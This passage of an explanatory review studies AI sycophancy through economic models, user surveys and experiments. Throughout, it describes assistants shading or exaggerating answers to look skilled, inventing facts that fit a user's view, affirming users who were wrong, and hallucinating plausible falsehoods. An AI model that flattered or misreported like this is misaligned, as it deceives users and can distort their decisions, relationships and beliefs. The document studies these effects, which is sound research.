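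Reputation models fit a single conversation with an AI assistant poorly, because they assume an expert who foresees how the client will judge her. If clients began to distrust agreement, she would change her advice, but a released AI model would keep following the same rule until its developer retrained it. Concern for reputation would have to affect the assistant's answers through the company, as it competes for users.

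The client can also test an assistant in a way he could hardly test a human adviser. He can ask about the same shares in two fresh conversations, saying in one that he expects a rise and in the other that he expects a fall, without giving reasons. If the assistant confidently agrees both times, he has learned what type of adviser it is, even if he never finds out what the shares did.

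## Does competing for users' trust make AI answers more sycophantic?

Users tend to leave an AI assistant once they decide it is unreliable, so a company competing for them wants its assistant to look accurate even on subjects where it isn't. Two economic models from 2026 describe how this incentive affects answers, and neither includes a reward for agreement itself. In one, the company exaggerates, and sycophancy appears only when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. In the other, competition can keep an informed speaker honest if the person choosing between two speakers breaks ties in a particular way.

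### Looking as good as advertised

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, by Xiaoyu Cheng and Pëllumb Reshidi, models a company that advertises what its assistant does best, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user who wants to know how fast the economy will grow can't tell whether the assistant is equally good at economics. He judges an answer by how likely it is to have come from an assistant as good as advertised. Such an assistant is the model's truthful type, which always reports its best estimate. If the real assistant is weaker on economics, the company chooses how to turn its estimates into answers.

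Suppose the user expects growth of 2%, and his prior is a normal distribution around that figure. An assistant's evidence is the true figure plus a normally distributed error. Let precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, be 1 for the prior and for the weaker assistant's evidence, and 4 for evidence of the advertised standard. By Bayes' rule, the weaker assistant's best estimate is halfway from 2% to the figure its evidence indicates, and the best estimate of an assistant of the advertised standard is 80% of the way.

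Honest answers from the weaker assistant therefore stay closer to the user's opinion. Their standard deviation is 0.71 percentage points, compared with 0.89 for the advertised standard, so an answer close to the user's opinion is a sign of weak evidence. The company commits to a reporting policy in advance, and Cheng and Reshidi assume that the user knows it. The user sees only one answer but knows how often each kind of assistant would give it.

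The company wants the user's odds that he has the advertised standard to be as high as possible, measured by their average logarithm. (Over many questions the logarithms add up, and a user leaves when the total falls far enough.) Three things reduce it:

1. The answers have a different distribution from those of the advertised standard. The size of this loss is the relative entropy between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical.
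2. A check reveals the true figure, and even honest answers from a weaker assistant tend to be further from it. The variance of the truth around an honest answer is 0.5 for the weaker assistant and 0.2 for the advertised standard. Each check therefore costs ½(0.5/0.2 − 1 − ln(0.5/0.2)), or 0.29, on average.
3. If the answer also differs from the assistant's own estimate, a check costs a further (answer − estimate)² / (2 × 0.2).

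The table compares honesty with two policies that stretch the distance between the user's opinion and the assistant's estimate.

| Policy | Loss from the answers alone | Loss from low precision, per check | Loss from distortion, per check | Total if the user never checks | Total if he always checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Stretch by 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
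| Stretch by 1.26 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.38 |

If the user never checks, the best factor is 1.26, because the weaker assistant's answers then vary exactly as much as those of the advertised standard. In general, Cheng and Reshidi's Theorem 1 covers a user who checks every answer with the same probability *a*. The best policy then multiplies every departure from his opinion by a single factor *k*, which in this example solves

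1/*k* − 0.625*k* = 2.5*a*(*k* − 1)

The left side is what the company gains by exaggerating slightly more, and the right side is what it loses from the extra distortion. At *k* = 1, where the answer is honest, the left side is 0.375 and the right side is zero, so the company always gains from some exaggeration. Even if the user checks everything, *k* is 1.09. An assistant whose best estimate is 3% would answer 3.26% to a user who never checks and 3.09% to one who always checks.

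Crawford and Sobel's adviser would have gained by committing to the truth. This company can commit to it, but honesty is never its best policy, whatever the user's checking habits, because honest answers reveal when the assistant is weak. The incentive to exaggerate can be small, though. Based on the totals in the table, for a user who starts at even odds and always checks, the chance of the advertised standard is 41.6% under honesty and 42.0% under the best exaggeration.

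Exaggeration also does limited damage to a user who knows the policy. A user who never checks and hears 3.26% knows that the best estimate is 3.26% if the assistant is as good as advertised and 3% if it is not. If the two cases are equally likely, he should expect 3.13%.

### Two answers or a whole scale

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper model, sources conformed to the audience's opinion because they wanted to resemble a truthful type. Here the same motive makes sources exaggerate. The results differ because weak evidence affects honest answers differently in the two models.

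In the R and L example, random errors made the less informed experts' honest verdicts more evenly divided between R and L than the true answers were, so these experts had to say R more often to look skilled. When the answer is an estimate on a scale, a careful source with weak evidence relies more on the prior, so its answers bunch around the audience's opinion. It has to spread them out to look skilled.

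The form of the answer matters as well as the number of possible states. If the experts in the R and L example had to state a probability instead of naming a state, skilled experts would say 0% or 100% for R. Less informed experts who answered honestly would say 37% or 90%, which would reveal that they were less skilled. To pass for skilled, they would have to exaggerate their confidence by saying only 0% or 100%, and they would still have to conform by saying 100% for R 70% of the time.

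The same incentive could therefore lead an assistant to agree with users too often on yes-or-no questions and to overstate its estimates on numerical ones.

### When users check what surprises them

Now suppose the user accepts expected answers and checks surprising ones. Checks hurt a weak assistant even when it is honest, so the company has a reason to give answers the user expects.

Cheng and Reshidi show that the company no longer tries to match the advertised standard's answers exactly. It aims for an adjusted distribution, in which the frequency of each answer is proportional to

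(how often the advertised standard gives it) × e^(−0.29 × chance of a check)

An answer that the user always checks thus gets about 75% of the weight of one that he never checks.

An assistant of the advertised standard gives answers very close to the user's opinion only 79% as often as an honest weaker assistant does, which is why exaggerating helped the weaker one. If the user never checks answers that match his opinion and checks nearly all the others, the adjustment reduces the weight of nearly every other answer to 75%. The target frequency of answers close to his opinion then rises to about 106% of the honest frequency, so an honest assistant agrees with him slightly too seldom to match the target. By Theorem 2, whenever the target puts more weight near the user's opinion than honest answers do, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some estimates, though it may still exaggerate others.

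In this example, the simplest version of the theorem's condition requires the user to check few of the expected answers. It would fail if he checked more than 19% of them and nearly all the unexpected ones, but sycophancy could still occur.

Sycophancy spreads as the company's claims become more impressive. Theorem 3 takes any range of estimates over which checking rises with surprise, and shows that the best policy is sycophantic throughout that range if the advertised precision is high enough. When the advertised standard is almost perfect, a check that finds any error is so damaging that little else matters. The company then chooses the answer that minimises

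chance of a check × (0.5 + (answer − estimate)²)

where 0.5 is the variance of the truth around the weaker assistant's own estimate. Suppose the user checks 10% of answers that match his opinion of 2%, and the chance rises by 20 percentage points for each point of difference. If the best estimate is 3%, an honest answer scores 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.150. An answer of 2.8% scores 0.26 × 0.54, or 0.140, which is better for the company.

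| Assistant's best estimate | Answer that suits the company |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 4.0% | 3.9% |

At the best estimate of 2.5%, the assistant simply agrees with the user. It would have been nearly honest if checking had been constant and the advertised standard almost perfect.

In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the chance of a check is zero for an answer that matches the user's opinion and rises quickly to 25% as the answer moves away from it. The assistant's best policy is to be sycophantic for about 85% of its estimates and to exaggerate the most surprising ones, where a bolder answer hardly raises the chance of a check. If the user instead checked 25% of all answers, the assistant would exaggerate every estimate by a factor of 1.19. However, the illustration assumes that the advertised standard's evidence is about 75 times as precise as the assistant's.

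### Predictions about topics

Raters' preference for agreement does not obviously explain why a model is more sycophantic on some subjects than on others. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the difference depends on the assistant's advertised and actual precision. Raising the advertised precision makes sycophancy more common, at least where more surprising answers are checked more. Lowering the actual precision on a topic eventually makes sycophancy rarer, because an assistant that knows almost nothing has estimates very close to the user's opinion and has to spread its answers to avoid standing out. Sycophancy also becomes rare when the assistant is nearly as precise as advertised, because the remaining distortion is mostly exaggeration. The size of the gap between advertised and actual precision is therefore a poor guide to how common sycophancy will be.

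The theory also predicts how far sycophantic answers move toward the user. For any two topics, if the advertised precision is high enough, the average move is larger on the topic where the assistant is more uncertain relative to the spread of its honest estimates. Moves are measured in units of that spread, and the prediction assumes that users check equally surprising answers equally often on both topics.

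Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, who found that language models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This fits the theory, but there are simpler explanations. Models probably have lower confidence in their answers on international law, and a user who claims expertise in it may deserve more weight.

### A judge who chooses between two speakers

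In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Johannes Hörner and Paula Onuchic model a judge who compares two speakers. One speaker knows the answer to a question and the other knows nothing about it. Both speakers know who is informed, but the judge doesn't. They answer at the same time, and she picks one of them. Each speaker cares only about being picked. The judge wants to pick the informed one and has a rough idea of the answer.

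Suppose the question is how much a country's exports changed last year, and every figure from a 10% fall to a 10% rise is equally likely. The judge has a clue that may be wrong by up to 5 percentage points either way, with every error equally likely. If her clue is 3%, she knows the true figure is between −2% and 8%.

Suppose also that the informed speaker is honest and the uninformed one picks a figure at random from the whole range. If only one answer is plausible, it must be the true one. If both are plausible, each speaker is equally likely to be the informed one, and the judge does equally well picking either. How she chooses between them in that case determines what the uninformed speaker will want to say.

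| Uninformed speaker's answer | Chance that the judge finds it plausible | Chance of winning if she tosses a coin between plausible answers | How often she must pick it when it is plausible | Chance of winning under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 5% rise or fall | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 10% rise or fall | 25% | 13% | 83% | 21% |

If she tosses a coin, the uninformed speaker should always say 0%, the answer most likely to fit her clue. This *pandering* ruins the equilibrium, because an answer of 0% would then be a sign of ignorance.

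The judge can remove the advantage of moderate answers by favouring the more extreme of two plausible ones, meaning the one further from 0%, the middle of the range. Under one rule that Hörner and Onuchic construct, she picks an answer of 7% over a more moderate one 72% of the time, and an answer of 10% over a more moderate one 83% of the time. Every answer then gives the uninformed speaker the same 21% chance of winning, so he is willing to answer at random.

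This bonus gives the informed speaker no reason to exaggerate, because it only offsets the risk that the judge will find an extreme answer implausible, and a speaker who tells the truth faces no such risk. If exports did not change, the informed speaker wins 71% of the time by saying so. If he claimed a rise of 5%, the judge would be able to rule out his answer half of the time.

Hörner and Onuchic prove that the judge can't do better than this. As long as the informed speaker is honest, the judge is right exactly when the uninformed speaker loses, so the judge and the uninformed speaker are playing a zero-sum game. Committing to a rule in advance or organising a longer debate would not raise her success rate, 79% in this example. Letting the speakers answer in turn would lower it if her clue were accurate to within less than 2.5 points and the informed speaker still told the truth. But this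 equilibrium is only the best of many, and in the worst, both speakers babble, giving her no information.

The result also depends on the judge making a choice. If each speaker's reward were instead the probability she gives to his being informed, two plausible answers would always earn 50% each, the same as a coin toss, and pandering would return. Hörner and Onuchic say this is why their informed speaker can be exactly honest while Ottaviani and Sørensen's usually can't.

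### When the uninformed speaker panders anyway

The uninformed speaker answers at random across the whole range only under rather special assumptions. Hörner and Onuchic change three of them, and in each case the informed speaker stays honest while the uninformed one gives answers closer to the middle.

Small changes in exports may be more common than large ones. If the probability falls in a straight line from its peak at 0% to zero at a 10% rise or fall, the uninformed speaker never reports a change of more than about 7.7%, although about 5% of true changes are larger. Changes that large are so rare that reporting one would not win often enough, even if the judge picked that answer whenever it was plausible and the other speaker's answer was not equally extreme.

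The judge may also trust one speaker more from the start, which makes that speaker more cautious when he is ignorant. If she gives him a 60% chance of being informed, and all changes are again equally likely, he stays within 6.7% of zero when he is ignorant. The less trusted speaker uses the whole range when he is ignorant.

Finally, the judge's clue may make some answers more likely than others without ruling any out. If large errors in her clue are possible but rare, and large changes in exports are no more common than small ones, the uninformed speaker still gives every answer some of the time, but gives moderate answers more often than they are true.

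Speakers also face different incentives when the judge must choose between one speaker and a fixed alternative instead of between two speakers. With no rival to beat, an uninformed speaker may give extreme answers too often, because a plausible extreme answer is strong evidence of knowledge.

### Chatbots, raters and hallucinations

Hörner and Onuchic apply this to human raters who compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. The informed speaker is a chatbot with the data or search tool it needs, and the uninformed speaker is a chatbot that lacks it but can still produce a plausible answer. If a company rewards whichever answer the rater picks, the comparison can train the informed chatbot to be truthful.

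So hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) come only from the uninformed chatbot. In the basic model, they have the same distribution as true answers, so on average they do not lean toward the rater's opinion. They should become more sycophantic on questions whose true answers are rarely far from the typical answer, and also when the chatbot already has a good reputation.

This would work only if raters behaved unusually. When both answers are plausible, the judge has no reason to prefer the extreme one, so she neither gains nor loses by favouring it. Real raters seem to lean the other way, since they tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. A company could instruct them to break ties in favour of the answer they expected less, but it would have to get the strength of this preference right. If the judge in the exports example always picked the more extreme of two plausible answers,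 an uninformed speaker facing an honest rival would do best to claim a change of at least 5%.

The usual training procedure also fits the model poorly. Raters often compare two responses that the same AI wrote from the same information, whereas the judge in the model knows that exactly one speaker is informed. Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to two speakers who are both partly informed, but their proof requires that the less informed speaker see only a noisy version of what the other sees. It does not cover two chatbots that draw on independent evidence, which is a natural way to describe rival companies' products.

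Comparing answers helps most when raters already know something. If the judge's clue were accurate to within 2.5 points instead of 5, she would pick the informed speaker 89% of the time instead of 79%, and would know the true figure for certain in 77% of cases instead of 58%. But listening would still reduce the variance of the less knowledgeable judge's beliefs by more on average, because she has more to learn.

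### How people check AI answers

Cheng and Reshidi's prediction of sycophancy depends on users checking surprising answers more often, and the evidence on this is mixed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Some of the selective users checked only answers that seemed wrong or strange. A quarter of participants described adjusting their checks to the consequences of an error, which may be unrelated to how surprising the answer is.

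Other surveys are less clear. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they fact-check AI responses only when the information seems obviously false. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews experiments that give the idea some indirect support. For example, mental-health professionals and students trusted an AI recommendation more when it matched their own preliminary diagnosis. But people who distrust advice that contradicts them may dismiss it rather than check it.

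In practice, each person's checking seems fairly constant from one question to the next. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, half of them wrong, and recorded which websites they visited. Of these people, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Checking depended mainly on the person and did not detectably depend on familiarity with the topic or on whether the chatbot was right. People who trusted chatbots checked less.

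In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company's loss is proportional to the chance that a user checks, so a mix of users who always check and users who never do gives the company the same incentive as one user who checks at the average rate. If that rate were 50% in the growth example, the best policy would be to exaggerate by a factor of 1.14.

This is not a direct test, however, because Yazan and colleagues did not ask people what they believed before seeing the chatbot's answer. Few people have an opinion about which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Participants were also more likely to look at non-AI sources when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, and a surprising answer might create that impression.

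The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that a check reveals the truth. Visiting more non-AI websites did not measurably improve people's accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results. Cheng and Reshidi expect unreliable checks to weaken but not remove the company's incentive to avoid scrutiny.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds that direct studies of how consumers verify AI advisers' answers in real settings are still rare. Without more such studies, we can't tell which of Cheng and Reshidi's two cases is more realistic.

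A rational user might not check surprising answers more often, either. In the growth example, if all assistants reported honestly, a surprising answer would suggest that the assistant had precise evidence. The user's expected squared error would be 0.37 after an answer that matched his opinion and 0.27 after one that was 2 points away. A user who only wanted an accurate figure would therefore check surprising answers less often. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking them more often is rational if the stakes rise fast enough with surprise, for instance if an employee is blamed for an error only when the answer led him to abandon the usual plan.

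### Commitment and the taste for agreement

Commitment is a more natural assumption for an AI company than for a human adviser, since a released AI model's behavior normally stays the same. But the policy in this game-theory model depends on how precise the assistant is on each topic and how surprising each estimate is. A company would have to know both, or find the policy by trial and error in training, using feedback that reflects what users learn from their checks.

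Users would also have to know the policy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users attributed ChatGPT's flattery to a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. Others saw it as a by-product of training, or blamed the human writing in the training data or the users themselves. People who disagree this much about why an assistant flatters them are unlikely to know how far it shades a given answer.

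Both theories also leave out any direct taste for agreement, which users seem to have. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI system again. As with the ratings of news outlets, a wish for accuracy could explain these results. Either way, a company may have a simpler reason for sycophancy than avoiding checks, since it makes users more willing to return.

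*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a model based on that simpler reason, in which the AI system directly prefers messages on the user's side. Suppose one user expects growth of 4% and another expects 0%, and each gives equal weight to their own opinion and the assistant's evidence. If they correctly allow for the sycophancy, the gap between their opinions shrinks from 4 points to 2. If the assistant shades its answers toward each user's opinion by 1 point more than they allow for, the gap shrinks only to 3.

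### What data would tell the models apart

Numerical questions are a good test because the explanations predict that answers will move in different directions. Researchers would ask the AI for an estimate without mentioning any opinion, then ask again after the user had stated one. They would have to correct for the opinion's value as evidence, as tests of sycophancy already try to do. The table shows what each theory predicts for a user who expects 4% growth when most people expect 2%.

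| Explanation | Best estimate is 3% | Best estimate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward for supporting the user's side | Answer above 3% | Answer above 5% |
| Reputation, constant checking | Answer below 3% | Answer above 5% |
| Reputation, surprises checked much more often | Answer above 3% | Answer below 5% |

The last row assumes that the advertised precision is high and that checking rises with surprise over this range. Atwell and colleagues found that language models move their probabilities toward the user's opinion, which is evidence against the middle row as a complete explanation.

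The test fails if the reward is for answers close to the user's opinion instead of answers on his side, because the predictions are then the same as those in the last row. Researchers would then have to vary how users check answers. They could train one copy of a model on feedback from simulated users who check all answers equally often, and another on feedback from users who mostly check surprising ones, without rewarding agreement in either group. Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts exaggeration in the first group and sycophancy in the second. It also predicts that removing the reward for agreement from ordinary training would not eliminate sycophancy, while an explanation based only on that reward predicts that it would.

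Researchers could test Hörner and Onuchic's theory by recording which answer raters pick when they consider two equally plausible, and whether an AI model trained on those choices panders less when raters favour the less expected answer. Hörner and Onuchic suggest varying the subject of the questions and what people know about the chatbot's identity and reputation, then examining its errors. Researchers could also switch off a chatbot's search tool during training to see whether its false answers have the same spread as true ones or cluster around what the rater already believed. The reputation test would also have to take place during training.

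## Do users see through an AI system that agrees with them?

A user who knows how strongly an assistant tends to agree with him can allow for it. In the earlier example, the assistant went along with 30% of mistaken opinions, and a client who knew this was 89% sure of R after the assistant said R. A client who thought the assistant always gave its honest opinion would be certain, although in every 100 cases it says R 79 times and is wrong in nine of them. Both clients follow its advice and choose correctly in 91 of 100 cases, compared with 70 without it. The naive client does worse only if certainty leads him to do something rash, such as borrowing money to buy more shares.

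But a client who knows the assistant's habits still cannot tell which nine answers are wrong. If the assistant agreed with every opinion, the client would learn nothing from its agreement. Sycophancy can therefore harm users who underestimate it, and it can also destroy information that even sceptical users cannot recover.

### A model of users who allow for sycophancy

The model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, shows how this discounting works. Its two users start with estimates of an unknown figure that are a distance *G* apart, like the growth forecasts of 4% and 0%. The AI has a signal *s*, which is the true figure plus a random error. It dislikes misreporting the signal but likes to be on the user's side, so it sends the message *m* that maximises

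−(*m* − *s*)² + 2*βdm*

The AI's best message is *s* + *βd*, where *s* is its signal, *β* measures how sycophantic it is, and *d* is +1 for the user with the higher estimate and −1 for the other. So the AI adds *β* to its signal for the first user and subtracts *β* for the second.

A user who expects sycophancy of size *e* reverses a shift of that size. He then averages the result with his own estimate, giving the AI's evidence a weight of *w*. Advice changes the distance between the two users by

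*w* × [2(*β* − *e*) − *G*]

If users expect the right amount of sycophancy, *β* and *e* cancel out, and the users move closer together however sycophantic the AI is. If they underestimate it, they converge less, but even quite naive users can still converge. With the growth forecasts, where *G* is 4, users would end up further apart only if they underestimated the shading by more than 2 percentage points.

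Sycophancy that varies unpredictably somewhat harms even users who are right about its average. If a user's prior and the AI's error both have a variance of 1, the user gives the AI's evidence a weight of 1/2. If *β* also has a variance of 1, the user can't tell how much of a message is flattery, so the weight falls to 1/3.

### Thirty decisions

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included how much to invest in a fund, how much money to give a stranger and how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either an ordinary prompt or instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Of the considerations it raised, 62%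 favoured the participant's leaning with the ordinary prompt and 77% with the confidence instructions.

Without a chatbot, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one narrowed it by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the convergence but did not leave people further apart than those without a chatbot.

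Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, what a sycophantic chatbot would do in these tasks. Most (82.3%) predicted that it would widen the gap, and only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The respondents had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them worry more about sycophancy.

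The participants seem to have learned something from the chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, but not when the conversation lasted longer. The balance of arguments predicted the results better than flattery did. The more sycophantic version did not backfire by making people suspicious, although about 10% of the experts had predicted that it would.

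Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are used to ordinary chatbots and correct for their slant, so only unusual sycophancy misleads them. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. In the model, users who corrected perfectly for the ordinary chatbot's slant and gave its evidence a weight of 0.21 would have converged by 0.22 standard deviations. Users who gave its evidence a weight of 0.5 and underestimated its slant by 0.30 standard deviations would have converged by the same amount. The experiment did not include an impartial chatbot, which would have helped to distinguish these cases.

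Participants who used AI at least once a week converged more than the others. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people learn to discount with experience. But these participants also found the conversations more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight. Thaler's receivers failed to allow for the senders' incentives even though they had practised as senders.

### Conflicts with other people

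The experiments of Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, are less reassuring. The researchers measured how much more often AI models affirm users' actions than humans do, and also tested how this affirmation affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. They read one reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

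| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on belief in being right (7-point scale) | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that varied neither the label nor whether participants knew they were dealing with AI, participants were also 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again.

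Participants trusted a reply less when its label said an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much as the same reply labelled as human-written. They also rarely commented on the bias. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of participants' written reflections on the sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical one. This suggests that some people mistook agreement for impartiality, but more than 90% of the reflections in each group did not mention objectivity.

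The table shows the difference between affirmation and criticism, so it can't show how much affirmation alone changed people's minds. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that he was right in a quarrel. He knows that the chatbot sides with everyone who was right and 51% of those who were wrong. The 51% is how often the models sided with Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. If the chatbot sides with him, he should be 75% sure that he was right. If it criticises him, he should conclude that he was wrong. His confidence therefore differs by 75 percentage points between the two replies, even though affirmation raises it by only 15 points and he discounts the affirmation correctly.

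Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because, they say, people often read neutral replies as mild approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral AI that presented several perspectives, with a second step to remove validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, talking once to a sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral AI. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. But the two studies measured different things, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

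### How a rational user can become certain of a falsehood

During long conversations with chatbots, Eugene Torres, an accountant, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that transcripts show both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling into delusion.

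Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who starts out 50% sure of a statement that is in fact true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user says whether she thinks the statement is true. If she is 70% sure of it, she says "true" with probability 70%.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
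3. With probability *π*, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each fact the chatbot reports changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations.

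A sycophantic chatbot makes it much more likely because her opinion affects what she hears next. Suppose *π* is 0.8. While she is undecided, 52% of the reported facts point to the truth. If early bad luck makes her 90% sure of the falsehood, only 20% of them do. Once her belief in the falsehood passes about 53%, the chatbot's reports will on average take her further from the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of *π*. The proportion of users who became at least 99% sure of the falsehood rose with *π* and was detectably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when *π* was 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users became that sure. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer users, because its inventions did not follow their opinions.

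They then tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, so it could only choose between the two true ones. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because at least one of the two facts supports the falsehood 64% of the time. The other was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She did not know *π*, but considered every value equally likely at first and learned about it as she went.

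The warning made false certainty much rarer. It was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5, but at higher values the user soon noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, false certainty remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when *π* was 0.2 or higher. The factual chatbot misled informed users more than the inventive one did, probably because selective facts make sycophancy harder to detect.

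If a warned user's initial beliefs about the chatbot are right, Bayes' rule implies that she will reach 99% certainty of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of *π* she considers possible. The rates are much higher in the first simulation because the user, though she reasons by Bayes' rule, is wrongly sure that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk can affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

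They also estimate that *π* is between 50% and 70% for leading models. This estimate is probably too high because it comes from *SycEval*, which also counted many changes from wrong answers to right ones as sycophantic.

### Evidence that fits the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, describes a related problem. A user tells a chatbot their hypothesis, and the chatbot generates examples as if it were true. The user then treats these examples as independent evidence from the world.

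In the R and L example, suppose many users are 70% sure of R, and 70% of them ask about R while 30% ask about L. The chatbot gives each user evidence that points to the state they asked about 80% of the time. Then 62% of users get evidence for R and become 90% sure of R, while the other 38% get evidence for L and become only 37% sure of R. The average belief in R is still 70%. If users keep choosing which state to ask about in line with their latest beliefs, about 70% of them will eventually be almost certain of R and 30% almost certain of L, whichever is true. An honest source would have led nearly all of them to the truth.

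Batista and Griffiths tested this with a guessing game and 557 participants. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how confident they were, and between rounds a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another example. If a participant guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. A chatbot instructed to challenge the guess might offer 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule.

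| Examples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions thus had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. A fifth version, instructed to praise participants and make them feel correct, did no worse than the ordinary one, with 11.8% of its users finding the rule. The problem in this task therefore seems to be the choice of examples rather than flattery.

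Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, so its responses weren't necessarily meant to please. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, and participants who saw random examples received better evidence than most people would find on their own. It therefore doesn't show whether the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than they would have been with no help.

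Discounting can't fully solve this problem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the AI's message still varies with its signal, so a user who knows how far the AI shifts its message can undo the shift. But a participant who knew that the chatbot had chosen 8-10-12 to fit her guess could only ignore the example. She would avoid false confidence but be no closer to the rule. To make progress, she would have to ask for examples that could prove her wrong.

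Real delusional conversations also contain much that neither model includes. In the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, for instance by saying an idea was worth billions. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. The logs support the idea of a feedback loop, but without comparable logs from people who did not become deluded, they can't show how much of the harm sycophancy caused.

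### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared sycophantic AI with different alternatives. A chatbot that gives somewhat more arguments for a user's view than against it may still move him away from that view if he would otherwise have heard no arguments. The same chatbot will leave him more confident than a critic would. The results of Conlon and Schwardmann and of Cheng and colleagues could therefore both hold for the same person.

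A study of political discussion fits this explanation fairly well. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version instructed to be objective, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, so more agreement did not always protect people's confidence.

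| Study | Subject | Compared with | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 kinds of decision | No chatbot | About three minutes per decision | People with opposite leanings moved closer together |
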